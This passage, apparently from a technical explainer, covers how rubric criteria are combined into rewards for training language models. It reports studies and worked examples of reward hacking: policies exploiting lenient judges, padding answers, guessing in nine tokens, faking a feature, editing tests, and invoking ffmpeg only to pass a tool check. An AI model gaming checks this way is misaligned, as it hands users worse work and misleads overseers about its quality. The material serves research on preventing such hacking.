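Measuring how much quality is lost in a real training run requires experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, designed theirs to separate two causes of reward hacking. One is a judge that credits criteria the answer does not meet. The other is a rubric that leaves out something important, which can cause reward hacking even when the judge applies the rubric correctly.

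The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 92.1% of criteria. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it played no part in training.

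Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the policy seemed to be learning was illusory. In the medical run, the training reward kept rising, while the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, also peaked, after 200 updates, and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the strong judge, the policy kept nearly all of its gain. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the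 weak judge in much the same way, so the problem was not limited to small models.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Better judges apparently still make all three types of mistake, only less often. Other researchers have deliberately produced similar exploitation by building biases into a judge.

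Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a score that averages accuracy on passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, the strong judge was as good as the panel, so some of the credits it gave during training that the panel rejected may be disagreements between equally reliable graders. The weak judge was only a few points worse, but the difference became large in training because the model was rewarded for answers that the weak judge graded wrongly.

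### A rubric that leaves things out

For the other cause, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong medical run with the original model on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of them. When it judged the answers without rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Its average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

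| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of rewarding criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of penalising criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a policy can meet by adding the same stock sentence to every answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

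Longer answers also contained more false statements. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria that reward content made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher. The policy seems to have become less accurate overall mainly because it said more.

A better judge cannot fix this, because it changes how answers are scored on the criteria but leaves the criteria the same. Suppose two answers meet the same 20 criteria, but one also has ten unnecessary sentences. A perfect judge gives both the same score, and if one of the extra sentences happens to meet a twenty-first criterion, it gives the padded answer a higher one. The strong judge did limit the damage. With it, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. One likely reason is that a strict judge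 gives no credit for vague, off-target text, which is poor by any standard. But even in science, the trained policy's answers beat the original model's only 37.6% of the time when the judges had no rubric.

The evidence that omitting criteria is the cause is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. A study of clinical rubrics attributes the problem to how the marks are combined instead. The size of the panel's preference also depends on its instructions to count false claims and mark down long answers containing several errors, but the growth in length does not depend on anyone's judgement.

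### Does a longer list help?

If omission is the problem, adding the missing criteria ought to help. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested this with the same small model and the same medical questions. One version of the reward added two general criteria to every rubric: every part of the answer should be necessary, and every claim should be correct. Another gave more weight to the criteria that penalise unwanted content. A third kept adding criteria during training, based on comparisons between the policy's answers and the original model's. The fourth, their own method, scored precision sentence by sentence. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model with the original, whose answers averaged 2,432 characters:

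| Reward | Preferred to the original model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on unwanted content | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Criteria added during training | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Precision scored by sentence | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria name exactly the qualities that got worse, but they made almost no difference. One reason may be their small share of the reward, since the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample averaged about 26 criteria. Another is that each criterion applies to the whole answer and is either met or not. A single unnecessary sentence is enough to fail it, so cutting forty of fifty unnecessary sentences doesn't increase the reward, whereas the sentence-level score improves with each cut.

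Ryu and colleagues define precision as the fraction of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and they combine it with coverage of the rubric so that neither can make up for a very low score on the other. The policy covered 32.5% of the rubric by weight, slightly less than the 35.7% under the standard reward. In science, where the standard reward did less harm, the gain was smaller. The trained model won 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 38.6% with the standard rubric and 42.5% with the two general criteria.

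These percentages depend on the judge's instructions. One model, trained with a different way of measuring precision, won 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% under another set. Ryu and colleagues did not report the standard rubric's result under the alternative instructions, so its 3.1% may be unusually low. The difference in length is much more reliable evidence.

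### Qualities that resist checking

It is easier to check that something is present than that nothing is wrong. A judge can confirm that an answer mentions a side effect by finding one sentence, but to confirm that the answer contains no false claim, it has to examine every sentence and know the truth about each. Similarly, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, rubric designers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways in which it could be misleading, bloated or overconfident.

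Whether a sentence is necessary is particularly hard to judge, because it depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Ryu and colleagues measured how closely five candidate judges' verdicts correlated with those of three leading models. The judge they chose had a correlation of 0.72 on whether an answer met a criterion and 0.70 on factual correctness, but only 0.53 on necessity. The correlation was 0.85 on which of two answers was better overall, so judges can agree fairly well that one answer is better while disagreeing about which of its sentences are unnecessary.

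Ryu and colleagues identify unnecessary sentences by asking a judge which of the rubric's criteria each sentence helps to meet, which is easier to answer than whether the sentence is necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so repetitive sentences get less. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. In a test on 40 answers, they could delete 40% of the sentences, starting with those marked unnecessary, and lose almost no coverage of the rubric. When they asked the judge about necessity directly, coverage fell steadily as they deleted sentences. But the criteria-based method gives no credit for anything the rubric omits, so training will tend to remove a sentence that warns of a danger the rubric's author forgot.

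Another response is to use the overall judgement that models find easier. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a single question's rubric covered only two to five broad dimensions of quality. To fill the gaps in chat rubrics, they added a reward model, which learns from comparisons between whole answers and gives each answer one overall score. They subtracted the part of this score that the rubric's dimensions already predicted and treated the remainder as an extra dimension. Late in training, the policy averaged 79.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, compared with 67.4 using the rubric alone and 77.1 using the reward model alone, so most of the improvement over the rubric came from adding an overall judgement. Wang and colleagues note that reward models tend to favour length, polished formatting and an authoritative tone, which a policy can exploit.

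*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria at each update, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on a template. This protects against overfitting to particular criteria, but it cannot reward qualities that no criterion measures.

If none of these methods works for a quality, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests weakening the incentive that displaces the quality rather than rewarding the quality indirectly. In training, that means stopping early. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that doesn't require a panel. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around the time the panel's score peaked, although the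 training reward was still rising. With the strong judge, it kept narrowing to the end of a run in which overall quality fell. The signal can therefore be used to detect that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that employers use rules where they cannot measure performance. In the repository example, the designer could stop the agent from editing files unrelated to the export feature, which would protect part of the code without anyone having to score it. This rule would not protect the clarity of the new code, which none of the four criteria measures. The designer could ask maintainers to compare a sample of the agent's changes from before and during training, and keep their verdicts out of the reward. If the maintainers increasingly prefer the earlier changes while the reward rises, the designer should stop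 training or revise the criteria.

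## How can several criteria be combined into one reward?

After choosing the criteria, a designer must decide how to combine the verdicts into one reward. Developers treat this step as an engineering choice and tune it for each project, according to *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026). The choice can determine what the agent learns, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

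Suppose the agent in the repository example has two options. It can change nothing and truthfully say so, which always meets E, S and H but never N. Or it can make an honest attempt at the spreadsheet export, which meets N 30% of the time, E 80%, S 50% and H 100%. The designer wants the agent to attempt the export. The table gives the average reward for each option under five rules, assuming that an attempt's results on different criteria are independent. Each letter stands for a score of 0 or 1.

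| Rule | Reward for one rollout | Doing nothing | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.4N + 0.3E + 0.15S + 0.15H | 0.60 | 0.585 |
| All must hold | N × E × S × H | 0 | 0.12 |
| Gate on N | N × (weighted sum) | 0 | 0.26 |
| Two groups | 0.7(N × E) + 0.3(S × H) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Priority order | (8N + 4E + 2S + H) / 15 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Training on the weighted sum would push this agent towards doing nothing. The groups and the priority order favour the attempt, but only narrowly.

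### Adding the scores

Write $c_i$ for the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight. The weighted sum is

$$R = \sum_i w_i c_i.$$

The sum gives credit for each criterion separately. This makes it easy to learn from, because an agent that fixes one more thing gets a higher reward even if the work is still far from finished. The drawback is that the agent can make up for missing N by meeting the easier criteria.

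Compared with doing nothing, an honest attempt gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 from N. It loses 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 by sometimes breaking existing tests and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 by sometimes writing too much code, a total of 0.135. If the other weights stay the same, an attempt earns more than doing nothing once the weight on N exceeds 0.45. This threshold depends on the task. For a harder feature, where attempts meet N only 2% of the time and do equally well on the other criteria, the weight would have to exceed 6.75. A designer who tunes the weights on easy tasks may therefore teach the agent to give up on hard ones. Success rates also change during training, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes a weight's effect.

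### Requiring everything at once

The product and the minimum both remove compensation:

$$R = \prod_i c_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \min_i c_i.$$

When every score is 0 or 1, the minimum and the product are both 1 if all the scores are 1, and both 0 otherwise. They differ only for graded scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.405. If the first two scores fall to 0.5, the minimum stays at 0.5 but the product drops to 0.125. The minimum gives credit only for improving the worst score, while the product rewards any improvement as long as no score is zero.

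Under either rule, an agent that does nothing earns 0, and so does one that produces a working export but changes two more lines than the limit allows. Neither rule uses the weights, so failing S alone cancels the whole reward, even though the designer considered S less than half as important as N. An unreliable criterion is especially harmful under these rules. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of truthful reports, 10% of otherwise perfect rollouts earn 0.

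The other drawback is that the reward becomes rare. Only 12% of honest attempts earn any reward, although 30% produce a working feature. An agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time meets all ten in 35% of rollouts, so this rule suits short lists of criteria better than long ones.

### Making one criterion a gate

A gate gives one criterion the power to cancel the reward and leaves the others as extras. Li and colleagues write it as

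$$R = c_g\,\frac{1 + \sum_{i \neq g} \lambda_i c_i}{1 + \sum_{i \neq g} \lambda_i},$$

where $c_g$ is the score on the gate and each $\lambda_i$ sets the value of an extra. The gate on N in the table is this formula with $\lambda_E = 0.75$ and $\lambda_S = \lambda_H = 0.375$. A rollout that meets only N earns 0.4, one that meets everything earns 1, and one that misses N earns 0 however tidy it is.

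*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, describes a model that raised its reward for good conduct by getting worse at the task. The hacking stopped when the developer gave that reward only for correct answers. The account recommends gating a reward in this way over adjusting the weights again, provided that enough rollouts pass the gate. A reasonable share did in this case, because the gate was a score that allowed partial credit. If a task's score is almost always zero, the agent almost never receives rewards for the other criteria and learns nothing from them. For such tasks, the account suggests training on worked examples first, allowing partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

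A gate also makes the reward depend heavily on one check. Suppose a faked export passes N 90% of the time, always meets E and S, and always fails H because the agent claims in its report that the export works. With the gate on N, the fake earns 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, on average, roughly three times as much as honest work. If all four criteria must hold, it earns nothing. But an agent that admitted the fake in its report would also meet H and usually earn the full reward.

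Correctness is often the obvious gate. When it is unclear which criterion to trust, Li and colleagues train the policy briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the policy least. They reason that a large change suggests the policy has found a shortcut. For instance, the repository agent trained on S alone might soon stop writing code. Li and colleagues caution that a small change does not guarantee that a criterion reflects what the designer wants.

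### Groups and priorities

Some criteria are valuable only in combination. An export that works but breaks the rest of the program is of little use, so the designer might give credit for N and E only when a rollout meets both. If $v_G$ is the value of a group $G$, the general rule is

$$R = \sum_G v_G \prod_{i \in G} c_i.$$

This gives partial credit for finished parts of the job but none for half-finished ones. It fails if the agent can complete a group without doing the task. In the table, an agent that changes no code earns 0.30 because it automatically meets S and H. Including N in every group fixes this and gives the same reward as the gate, because N × (weighted sum) expands to 0.4N + 0.3NE + 0.15NS + 0.15NH.

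A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, compares rollouts on the most important criterion first and uses the next criterion only to break ties. If each criterion is scored 0 or 1, a designer can express this order as a weighted sum in which each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1. A rollout that meets only the most important criterion then scores 8 and outranks one that meets the other three, which scores 7.

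That puts individual rollouts in the right order, but training responds to average rewards. If honest attempts met N 20% of the time instead of 30%, their average would fall to 0.45, below the 0.47 for doing nothing. When no rollout in a group meets N, only E, S and H determine the order, and the agent that did nothing ranks first. A gate gives every rollout in that group a zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group but isn't rewarded for doing nothing.

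When scores are graded, a strict order also lets the smallest gain on the first criterion outweigh any loss on the rest. A threshold on the first criterion avoids this. In an example from *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent chooses among three actions. It discards the one whose average score on the first criterion is below the threshold, and takes the faster of the other two. But the designer has to choose the threshold, and the agent gains nothing by exceeding it.

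### What a weighted sum cannot select

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on several rewards at once, a policy is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The efficient policies form the Pareto frontier. In some cases, a designer cannot reach every point on the frontier by choosing weights for the rewards.

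Suppose the agent can write the export in three ways, and consider only whether it works (N) and whether the change is short (S):

| Way of working | Meets N | Meets S | Meets both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Minimal | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Balanced | 40% | 40% | 16% |

All three are efficient, since none beats another on both criteria. With a weight of $w$ on N and $1-w$ on S, the thorough way earns $0.1 + 0.8w$, the minimal way $0.9 - 0.8w$ and the balanced way 0.4. Whatever $w$ is, one of the first two earns at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced way. On a graph of S against N, the balanced point lies below the straight line that joins the other two. This makes the frontier non-convex, or dented, and a weighted sum cannot select a point inside a dent.

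Other rules can. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, recommend the Tchebycheff rule, which looks at how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on each objective and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. Leaving out a small constant, the quantity to minimise is

$$\max_i \lambda_i\,(V_i^* - V_i),$$

where $V_i$ is the policy's average on objective $i$, $V_i^*$ is the highest average that any policy achieves, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. Here the highest average is 0.9 on both criteria. With equal weights, the thorough and minimal ways each have a worst shortfall of 0.8 and the balanced way has one of 0.5, so the rule selects the balanced way.

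Experiments in simple environments partly support this. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), weighted sums missed the dented parts of the frontier even with 11 sets of weights. The Tchebycheff rule did substantially better but still missed some solutions, and under both rules the agent lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the logarithm of the product can also find solutions in the dented parts in theory, but the paper reports failures with such nonlinear rules in practice.

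This argument assumes that the agent always works in the same way, but language models are stochastic policies. If the agent works thoroughly half the time and minimally half the time, it meets each criterion in 50% of rollouts. That beats the balanced way on both criteria, so the balanced way is no longer efficient. Qiu and colleagues prove that if policies can be stochastic, weighted sums with positive weights can reach every efficient policy.

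Even so, the weights may give the designer little control. At $w = 0.49$ the best policy is always minimal, and at $w = 0.51$ it is always thorough. At 0.5 every mixture of the two earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one training will find. Under the Tchebycheff rule, by contrast, different weights select different mixtures.

A weighted sum has another limitation, even with random policies, because its average depends only on how often the agent meets each criterion, not on how often it meets several in the same rollout. The half-and-half agent meets N and S 50% of the time each, but it produces a change that is both working and short in only 9% of rollouts. The balanced way does so in 16%. The product reflects this difference because it combines the criteria within each rollout before averaging. For a maintainer who needs one change with both qualities, this is a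 stronger objection to weighted sums than the shape of the frontier.

Whichever rule combines the criteria, training may not find the policy that scores highest under that rule. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for balancing several objectives, an objective with a sparse reward was hard to optimise alongside others, and the trained policies did not reach the best values for that objective.

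### When to use a constraint or a large penalty

To set a weight, a designer has to decide how much of one criterion to give up for more of another. How many working exports would justify one broken feature elsewhere? It is often easier to say how much is enough, for example that existing tests should still pass in at least 95% of rollouts. The designer can then maximise N subject to that constraint. The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into an adjustable penalty:

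$$L = \bar{N} + \lambda\,(\bar{E} - 0.95), \qquad \lambda \geq 0,$$

where $\bar{N}$ and $\bar{E}$ are the shares of rollouts that meet N and E. The policy learns to increase $L$, while a second rule adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each update, with a step size $\beta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(0.95 - \bar{E})\bigr).$$

The multiplier rises while the agent breaks more tests than the limit allows and falls when it breaks fewer. At any moment the reward is still a weighted sum, N + λE apart from a constant, but training sets the weight λ automatically. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this method for applications such as video game characters, because engineering a reward by hand takes several attempts and can lead to reward hacking. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) trains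 robots with only constraints and their multipliers, and no main reward.

An agent can satisfy a constraint on an average by doing nothing on most tasks. In the repository example, honest attempts meet E 80% of the time, below the required 95%, so $\lambda$ starts to rise. When it reaches 1.5, the average reward for an attempt is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.5, the same as for doing nothing. An agent that attempts a quarter of the tasks and ignores the rest then meets E in exactly 95% of rollouts, which satisfies the constraint, but delivers a working export in only 7.5%. Training may avoid this if the agent learns to break fewer tests, and the designer can help by applying the constraint only to rollouts in which the agent changes the code.

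A constraint is the better choice when the designer can state an acceptable level and cares little about exceeding it. A weight is better when every improvement has some value and the designer accepts losing some of one criterion to gain more of another. Neither is suitable for an act that should never happen, such as editing the tests, since an agent can meet a 95% constraint and still edit them in one rollout out of twenty.

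For such acts, a designer can subtract a penalty large enough to outrank everything else:

$$R = R_0 - P v,$$

where $R_0$ is the rest of the reward and $v$ is 1 if the agent does the forbidden thing and 0 otherwise. If $R_0$ lies between 0 and 1, any $P$ above 1 puts every rollout with a violation below every rollout without one. When rewards arrive at each step and later ones count for less, the penalty has to be larger the longer the harm takes to appear. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large it must be for safe actions always to rank above unsafe ones.

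The penalty must also be larger when violations can happen by accident. Suppose a faster method of working adds 0.1 to $R_0$ and raises the risk of an accidental violation from 1% to 2%. The faster method earns more on average unless $P$ exceeds 10. *ROSARL* (2023) derives the exact threshold for a given environment. The threshold depends partly on how much control the agent has over where it ends up. With any smaller penalty, the policy that earns the most reward does not minimise the probability of an unsafe outcome.

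However, a very large penalty can make doing nothing the best policy. If the designer rewards N and subtracts $P$ for breaking an existing test, an honest attempt earns $0.3 - 0.2P$ on average, which is negative once $P$ exceeds 1.5. Large penalties work best for acts that the agent can always avoid while doing the job, such as tampering with the tests, and they work only if the designer can detect those acts reliably.

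### EnvFactory: two ways to check tool use

Rewards for real agents usually mix several of these rules. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, train agents to use tools in 85 simulated services, covering areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each service has a database that the agent's calls can change. The reward is a weighted sum with a penalty:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

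The trajectory term $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's tool calls match a reference solution. On its own it would penalize valid work, because an agent can often look things up in a different order or use slightly different settings and still succeed. The state term $R_{\text{state}}$ prevents this by checking whether the database ends up equivalent to the reference. The state term is not enough on its own either because, for example, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state when the user only asks for information. The length term discourages needlessly long sequences of calls.

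Xu and colleagues trained agents with five values of $\alpha$ and tested them on a tool-use benchmark. Accuracy was highest, at 41.4%, with equal weights on the two main terms, and lower with either term alone. The sum still lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on the other. If the trajectory term is roughly the share of matching calls, then with equal weights an agent that gets nine out of ten calls right but leaves the database in the wrong state receives a reward of about 0.45 before the length penalty.

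### RUBAS: safety without empty answers

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, train agents to use tools safely. The rubric for each task covers four dimensions: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user. Programs check almost all the criteria, and a model decides only whether a response is a refusal. The score for each dimension runs from −1 (no criteria met) to 1 (all met), and a weighted average of the four gives $R_{\text{rubric}}$. The complete reward is

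$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{rubric}} + R_r & \text{if the rollout is complete,} \\ -0.5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The condition handles rollouts that the rubric cannot score reliably because they hit the length limit before the agent finishes. The term $R_r$ is −0.6 if the agent gives no reasoning in its final response and 0 otherwise. Loye and colleagues added this penalty because the policy could omit its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria.

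The weight of each dimension depends on the type of request. Helpfulness has two thirds of the weight for harmless requests and none for harmful ones, so an agent cannot make up for a dangerous action by being useful. Some criteria are mandatory, and violating one gives its whole dimension a penalty score. Loye and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with one dimension removed at a time to see what each contributed. Removing the criteria for a safe response lowered the safety score by 12.0 points. Removing those for tool inputs raised it by 6.2 points but lowered a measure of general tool use by 3.8, so the tool-input criteria seem to help mainly with doing the task properly.

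Both additions are fixed amounts, so the rest of the reward can still outweigh them. An agent gets a higher reward by omitting the reasoning if that lets it meet more than an extra 30% of the rubric by weight. An agent that would meet less than 25% of the rubric gets a higher reward by running out of space than by finishing. These situations may not arise in practice, but a designer can find them by calculating the reward for a few bad rollouts before training.

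### Code-X: tiers for agents that watch and listen

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, train agents to answer questions about video and audio files by running programs on them, for example to extract frames or transcribe speech. Their training method, Code-X, uses a reward aimed at three failures: guessing without examining the files, ignoring the relevant medium, and making broken or forbidden tool calls. The reward is

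$$R = \text{base} + r_{\text{mod}} + r_{\text{tool}}.$$

The base is 1.0 if the answer is correct and the agent made at least one tool call, used a tool suited to the medium, and did not try to read the answer key or leave its workspace. It is 0.2 for any other rollout in which the agent finishes properly and submits an answer, and −0.2 for most other endings. The term $r_{\text{mod}}$ subtracts 0.3 if the task involves video or audio and the agent used no suitable tool. The term $r_{\text{tool}}$ subtracts up to 0.5, depending on the proportion of bad tool calls. If the agent runs out of time, steps or space without answering, the rollout scores 0 and is excluded from training.

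For a question about a video, with no bad tool calls, this gives:

| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Examines the video and answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Examines the video and answers wrongly | 0.2 |
| Guesses without examining the video, right or wrong | −0.1 |

With the gate, a lucky guess earns no more than an unlucky one, which a pass/fail reward on the answer could not achieve. When every rollout in a group gets a hard question wrong, the 0.2 for a wrong answer distinguishes agents that finished properly from those that did not, so the model can still learn from the group.

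The gate tests whether the agent examined the video by searching the agent's commands for the names of suitable tools. An agent could therefore pass without examining the video, by running the video program ffmpeg just to print its version number. About two thirds of the training questions were multiple-choice. If a question has four options, an agent that does this and then guesses earns 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40 on average. Studying the video earns more than this only if the agent already answers better than chance when it does so.

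## Is it safer to add criteria up or to make some of them conditions?

In the repository example, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one that made an honest attempt under a weighted sum, and lower under a gate. Those scores were invented, but several researchers have trained real models on the same criteria combined in different ways. Sums usually did more damage than gates, but some strict rules failed as badly as the sum. In a study of medical advice, every way of combining the criteria left the model's answers less appropriate than before training.

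### Why the easier criterion wins

Li and colleagues analyse a simple model with two criteria, each scored 0 or 1. The primary criterion is what the designer mainly wants, such as a correct answer. The secondary criterion is a welcome extra, such as a short answer. The policy can choose an easy response, a hard response, or a third that meets neither criterion. The easy response always meets the secondary criterion and also meets the primary one with probability $\eta$. The hard response meets both criteria with probability $\eta$. When it doesn't meet both, it meets only the primary criterion with probability $\rho$ and otherwise meets neither.

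A rule is symmetric if the criteria are interchangeable, so that meeting only the primary one earns as much as meeting only the secondary one. Call this amount $m$, and let meeting neither earn 0. The two ways meet both criteria equally often, so they differ only in the remaining cases, where the easy way always earns $m$ and the hard way earns it with probability $\rho$. On average, the easy way therefore earns more by

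$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,m.$$

This is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ equals 1. Li and colleagues prove that when it is positive, GRPO's average update drives the policy towards always using the easy way, wherever training starts.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9. The hard way is correct 91% of the time and the easy way only 10%. If the reward is the average of the correctness and brevity scores, the easy way earns 0.55 and the hard way 0.505. Li and colleagues calculated how a policy changes if it starts by using the hard way in 45% of responses and the easy way in 5%. The hard way becomes more common at first, but after about 10,000 updates the policy uses the easy way 99% of the time. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, the policy ends up earning about 0.19, while one that always used the hard way would earn 0.83.

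Their remedy, trust-anchored gating (TAG), makes the primary criterion a gate. Suppose a wrong response earns 0, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a correct and short one earns 1. The hard way averages 0.505 and the easy way 0.10. Li and colleagues prove that with this gate the policy moves towards the hard way from any starting point, as long as the hard way sometimes succeeds.

Both proofs describe where training eventually ends, but a real run may stop long before that point. With some values of $\eta$ and $\rho$, the calculated policy took about a million updates to reach it.

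### Short answers and fast programs

To test the prediction, Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The primary criterion was a correct final answer. In one test, the secondary criterion was a response shorter than 200 tokens, which a correct solution can meet. In another, the secondary criterion was a negative final answer, which is right for only about 5% of the problems. This criterion imitates a flawed grader that gives credit for a minus sign.

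The table shows the results for the larger model. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four tries.

| Reward | Brevity test: pass@4 | Brevity test: average tokens | Brevity test: correct and short | Negative-answer test: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 |
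| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 |

When the reward added brevity to correctness, the model stopped working through problems and guessed an answer in about nine tokens. It still got more problems right than the untrained model, probably because the 512-token limit cut off many of the untrained model's responses. The sum also produced more responses that were both correct and short than training on correctness alone, and the gate produced still more. Compared with correctness alone, the gate shortened responses by 44% and lowered pass@4 by about five points.

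The minimum gives no reward for meeting only one criterion, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, yet it did as badly as the sum. Under the minimum, a long, correct solution gets no reward, while a bare guess gets the full reward whenever it is right, about one time in five. The untrained model almost never wrote solutions that were both correct and short, so guessing was probably the easiest way to get any reward. In the negative-answer test, the minimum can give a reward only on the 5% of problems whose answer is negative, and the model learned to give negative answers 76% of the time. The gate avoids this because a correct solution that misses the secondary criterion still gets half the reward.

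Giving correctness nine times the weight of the other criterion worked in one of four cases. In the negative-answer test, the larger model kept nearly all its accuracy, but the smaller model's accuracy fell to 0.040. In the brevity test, accuracy collapsed for both models. Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the shift to negative answers, but every run ended with almost all answers negative. GRPO's normalisation can give a small weight much more influence than its size suggests.

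An automatically adjusted weight did no better. In the brevity test, Li and colleagues used a Lagrangian multiplier to enforce a requirement that at least half of the responses be short. The multiplier fell to zero within about 20 updates after the policy met the requirement, leaving correctness as the only reward. But the model was still giving nine-token answers at the end of training, with a pass@4 of 0.222. Training cannot reinforce written-out solutions once a policy has stopped producing them.

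The results for programming were similar. The primary criterion was that a program passed all its tests, and the secondary one was that it ran in under 60 milliseconds. For the 4-billion-parameter model, pass@4 was 0.459 before training, 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with the gate. With the sum, the model had learned to write fast programs that gave wrong answers. In a harsher test, the time limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met. Under the sum, the larger model's pass@4 fell to 0.108 and the smaller model solved no problems, while the gate preserved the accuracy of both. With only 185 test problems, small differences between the gate and correctness alone mean little.

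In the negative-answer test, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters trained on the summed reward did as well as one trained on correctness alone for most of the run. Its accuracy then collapsed from about 70% to 4%, a problem that checking the run halfway through would not have revealed.

The gate's advantage was smaller for two of Meta's Llama models in a brevity test. Rewarding correctness alone gave 76.6% accuracy for both, while the gate gave 65.7% for the smaller model and 62.7% for the larger. The sum and the minimum kept the larger model's accuracy between 55% and 62%, because the model learned to reason within the length limit instead of guessing.

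Li and colleagues invented the secondary criteria for these experiments, and each is a crude threshold that a model can meet by barely attempting the problem. Secondary criteria in real projects, such as following a house style, may be harder to meet without doing the task, which would make adding the criteria up less dangerous. Every experiment also had exactly one primary criterion, and the method does not yet handle tasks with several equally important requirements.

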